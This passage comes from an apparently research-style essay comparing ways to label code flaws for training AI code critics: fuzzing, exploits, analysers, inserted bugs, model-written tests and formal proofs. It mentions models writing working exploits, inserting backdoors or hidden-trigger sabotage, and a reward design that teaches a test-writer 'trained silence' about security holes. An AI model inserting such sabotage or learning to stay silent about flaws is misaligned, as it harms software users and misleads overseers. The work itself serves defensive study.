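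matklad wrote a new fuzzer, which found a different bug in the same version and then the original one. For algorithms, matklad recommends writing a second version that is slow but simple and comparing the answers. As matklad admits, the trial is weak evidence, because matklad already knew which bug to look for. The unexpected bug is more persuasive.

A property that should hold for every input can also serve as an oracle. For the "/safedir" function, the property could be that every file it opens lies inside the directory. A random path beginning with "/safedir2" would expose the startswith() mistake even if nobody had thought of that path, though a fuzzer might need many attempts to produce one. Anthropic built an agent that infers such properties and tests them on varied inputs. It found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have patched several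 of the bugs.

The researchers had to check these findings extensively by hand. An inferred property can be wrong or can repeat the programmer's mistake. For example, an agent that read the "/safedir" function might conclude that the function should open any path beginning with those characters.

Random testing may also fill a dataset with flaws that hardly matter. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, reports filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wonders whether cases that billions of people have never hit matter. This doubt is fair for ordinary bugs but applies less to security holes, because attackers look for them.

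Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best. That result is encouraging for teams that can't build an oracle for every project, though someone still has to confirm the reported bugs.

### Attacks and timings as labels

Attacks can be used to label vulnerabilities that never cause a crash, but whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Claude Mythos Preview, that model produced working exploits 181 times. A pipeline that required a working exploit would have recorded most of Opus 4.6's attempts as evidence that the code was sound. The pipeline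 could still use crashes to label memory errors, but not missing permission checks, which don't cause crashes.

Attacks can also measure severity, which a failed test usually can't. Across about a thousand open-source projects, Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can produce on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Anthropic also measured how much simulated money models could steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A contract may pay the wrong person without any error message, so the theft serves as the oracle. A critic trained on such grades might learn to rank a serious vulnerability above a harmless crash, but both projects evaluated the attackers and did not train critics.

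Timing tests can add slow code to a dataset if the workload is large enough. Because timings vary between runs and machines, a team would have to label code slow only when it took much longer than a reference version. The dataset would then lack moderate inefficiencies, and someone would have to supply the reference. The speed benchmarks described earlier used timings to grade the models that wrote the code, so they don't show whether a critic trained on those timings would notice slow code by reading it.

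### Labels from rules, repairs and reviews

A static analyser reports code that matches rules its developers have written. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, from properties specific to one program, such as a rule that every voter can vote only once. One rule can cover a universal property in all programs, but a program-specific property needs somebody to state what that program should do. VentureBeat similarly reports that commercial security scanners catch known types of vulnerability but miss access-control flaws that no rule covers.

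Analysers can report duplicated or overcomplicated code, which tests can't, but they miss most of the concerns that human reviewers raise. A critic trained only on an analyser's warnings would mostly learn to imitate the analyser. Kadam's results on gaming also suggest that code with fewer warnings isn't necessarily better.

Repairs in a project's history show what people eventually decided was wrong. Ye and colleagues used such repairs to build the vulnerability part of their dataset, without requiring a failing test for any entry. They started with 217,403 public records and kept 9,759 that linked to a labelled patch on GitHub. They could extract the repaired code for 8,487, or about 4% of the original records.

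The remaining selection favours flaws that somebody reported, repaired and documented in a convenient form. Crashes found by fuzzing go through a similar selection. Ye and colleagues found 28,348 bugs in OSS-Fuzz but could match only about one in seven to a repair, because the matching relied on developers mentioning the bug's identifier in their notes on the change.

The clearest gain so far from training on different labels came when He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev used repair histories to train bug detectors. Their experiments don't show how much a current critic would improve at finding security or performance flaws.

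Review comments would add many maintainability flaws to a dataset, but they would also reflect the reviewers' habits and blind spots. The closest trial had discouraging results. McAleese and colleagues trained some critic models only on natural mistakes, and these did worse, possibly because the raters' labels were unreliable. A team of maintainers with a shared standard might label code more consistently than those raters.

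### Inserted flaws

Whoever inserts a flaw knows where it is and can label it without waiting for a failure. A person or model could insert a slow loop, paste the same check into ten functions, or hide a backdoor. Insertion is also the only method that can supply examples of sabotage on demand. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs and had mixed results on natural ones.

Inserting bugs automatically often brings back the selection for observable failures. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent insert bugs into six Java projects. They chose ten bug types from the rules of the static analyser CodeQL, considering only types that a test can reveal, and put each bug in code that an existing test ran. If the test still passed, the agent had to revise the bug until the test failed or the attempts ran out. This produced 1,300 cases, all observable failures, for about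 $16,500, or roughly $13 each.

Requiring a failed test makes sense because an inserted change that fails no test may be harmless. For some flaws, other checks could replace this requirement. A timing test could confirm a slowdown, and a simple tool could count the copies of a duplicated function. Sabotage that only hidden inputs trigger is also easy to confirm, because whoever inserted it knows the trigger.

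Inserted bugs can at least look natural. Qi and colleagues paired 700 of their inserted bugs with 700 historical bugs of similar size from the same projects, then asked two language models which patch in each pair was more realistic. The models picked the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers added obvious traces of insertion to some patches, the models were right 92.0% and 84.5% of the time, so they could detect crude fakes.

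This counters the objection that inserted bugs are always recognisable, but it doesn't show whether they make good training data. The models judged patches one or two at a time, not the mix of bugs in the whole dataset. Even if every example looked real, the ten types would still be a narrow sample. A critic also has to find a bug in a complete program, where it matters how often the mistake occurs and where it is, as well as what it looks like.

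### Models that write tests to expose bugs

When a model writes a test that exposes a latent flaw, the flaw becomes an observable failure and its capture probability rises. WITNESSGYM measures how well agents can write such tests. It removes the test that originally exposed each bug and gives an agent the project, a description of the bug type and the location of the flawed code. The agent must then write a new test that exposes the bug.

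The best of six agents, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of its trials, and the weakest in 18.2%. Telling the agents which functions the original test had run raised success rates by only 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Knowing which functions to run evidently isn't enough, because the agent also has to choose the right input and determine the correct result.

Some types of bug remain harder to capture than others. The published counts for the best agent add up to 100 trials for each type. The agent exposed 81% of the cases in which a function used a missing value, which normally stops a Java program with an error. It exposed 64% of the cases in which somebody had reversed a condition that guards an action, and 62% of those in which an item went to a wrong but valid place in a collection. These last two types can produce a wrong result without an error message, so the agent has to supply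 its own oracle.

In a mining pipeline, the agent would have to find the flaw itself. If a reviewer noticed 40% of such bugs, and a test-writer could expose 69% of the ones it was told about, the pipeline would capture about 28%. Newer models should do better at both steps, but the pipeline will still never capture code whose only flaw is poor structure.

A poor test can also do harm. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *EXECCRITIC* that an agent that writes both a repair and its test may make the same mistake in both. For example, an agent that overlooks empty lists will neither handle them nor test for them. Their system, which is separate from Cao and He's similarly named ExecuCritic, gives the two jobs to different agents. The test-writer writes a test from a reported issue, and the system accepts the test only if it fails on the faulty code. The repair agent can't change the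 test afterwards.

A test counted as successful if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair. Before additional training, the open model Qwen3.5-35B wrote such a test for 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised this rate to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training.

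The table shows how the source of the tests affected the share of issues that an untrained repair agent resolved.

| Source of tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Untrained test-writer | 57.3% |
| Trained test-writer | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Official tests | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained model made the repairs worse, because the repair agent changed its code to satisfy wrong or incomplete requirements. A mining pipeline that used those tests would label some correct programs as buggy and some buggy ones as correct. Training fixed much of this problem for Python, but the skill transferred unevenly to other languages. Without further training, the test-writer succeeded on 66.7% of Rust issues and only 2.4% of Java issues.

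The training reward also limits which flaws the test-writer learns to expose. During training, Tao and colleagues ran each test on up to eight attempted repairs. They calculated its balanced accuracy as

BA = ½(TPR + TNR)

where TPR is the share of correct repairs that passed the test and TNR is the share of incorrect repairs that failed it. A successful test normally earned 1 point if BA was 1, 0.5 if it was at least 0.8, and 0.2 if it was lower.

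However, a repair counted as correct if it passed the official tests. Suppose four repairs are correct by that standard and four are incorrect, and one of the "correct" ones has a security hole. A test that separates the two groups but misses the hole earns a reward of 1. A test that also exposes the hole fails one of the "correct" repairs, so TPR falls to 0.75, BA to 0.875, and the reward to 0.5. If the developers' own repair has the hole, the reward is zero. A test-writer can therefore acquire trained silence much as a critic can.

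### Proofs that cover every input

A formal proof uses a mathematical model of a program to show that a stated property holds for all inputs within some limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a trial with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already tested them heavily.

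According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test runs a library on a sample of inputs and checks for a crash, while a proof of the specification must show that no input can cause one. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. A proof-checking program verifies the proofs.

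EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that a program can't crash, misuse memory or violate one of its own assertions. The proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a modelled version of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This is direct evidence that a stronger oracle can uncover latent security flaws in heavily tested code. A proof doesn't depend on luck to reach the flaw, produce a wrong state or carry the error to the output, which are three of the four steps from a flaw to a failed test, but somebody must still state what would count as wrong.

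A proof that the "/safedir" function never crashes would therefore hold for the startswith() version, the slow version and the one with ten copies of the check. Somebody would have to specify which files the function may open before a proof could rule out the startswith() version. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard, but most software has no such standard.

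Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now writing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, which gives them an interest in this view, but it also follows from how proofs work. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. They accept that the bugs were real, but say the exercise doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

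Proofs can also rest on unproved assumptions. A review by the Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind one set of published proofs, including the consistency of memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. A saboteur who knew such assumptions could hide a flaw in a part that was assumed to be correct. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* also points out that even a correct formal model can be so awkward that proving anything further about it is very difficult.

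For training critics, the correct code that proofs identify may be as useful as the bugs they reveal. A formally verified library is a much better source of correct code than one that has only passed its tests, as long as it is labeled with the property the proof covers.

### Combining the sources

If two methods catch a flaw independently, with probabilities e₁ and e₂, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂). In the invented example, tests caught 4% of security flaws. Adding attacks that catch 30% would raise the total to about 33%. Attacks would catch no maintainability flaws, but reviewers who noticed 40% of them would raise the share caught from zero to 40%. Real methods tend to catch the same easy flaws, so they are rarely independent, and the gain for security would probably be smaller.

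The overlap between two methods can also help to estimate how many flaws both missed, which isn't possible with a single mined dataset. Suppose attacks find 30 security flaws in a set of programs, expert reviewers find 20, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewers found a fifth of the attacks' flaws. If they also found a fifth of all flaws, there are about 100 in total, and both methods missed 56. This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same easy flaws, and it leaves out flaws that neither method could find.

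Pooling the labels could still train the critic to stay silent about flaws that a source didn't check for. If one source labels a program sound because it passed its tests and another finds that it is insecure, the program should be labeled insecure. It is better to keep a separate label for each property, such as "passes its functional tests", "speed unknown" and "no memory errors on inputs under 64 MB". The critic would then earn no reward for approving a program's speed when nobody had measured it.

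There is little evidence on mixing. The bug-detector experiments suggest that a few real mistakes help more at the end of training than mixed in with many inserted ones. The mixture that gave Sonwane and colleagues their best repair results contained only observable failures. Zhu and colleagues call for specialised datasets of underrepresented defects, which would make better experiments possible.

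The table covers the trials in this and earlier sections. "Yes" means a method has revealed flaws of that kind, "possible" means it could but the trials did not test this, and "no" means it cannot reveal them directly. A dash in the last column means none of these trials trained a critic on such labels, though others may have.

| Method | Performance | Maintainability | Latent security | Sabotage | Effect on a trained critic |
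|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash detectors and fuzzing | Possible, with a time limit | No | Yes, mainly memory errors | Clues in the XZ case | – |
| Written or inferred properties | Possible | No | Possible | Possible | – |
| Attack and timing tests | Yes, but noisy | No | Yes | A clue in the XZ case | – |
| Static analysers | Possible | Yes, for simple patterns | Yes, but many missed | Possible | – |
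| Review comments | Possible | Yes | Yes, but often few | Possible | Worse with raters' reports alone |
| Repairs in project histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after discovery | Better on wrong operators and variables |
| Inserted flaws | Possible | Possible | Possible | Partly, with bugs hidden from a critic | Better on natural bugs, with omissions |
| Model-written tests | Possible | No | Possible | Possible | – |
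| Formal proof | Possible, with a stated limit | No | Yes, for stated properties | Possible, for stated properties | – |
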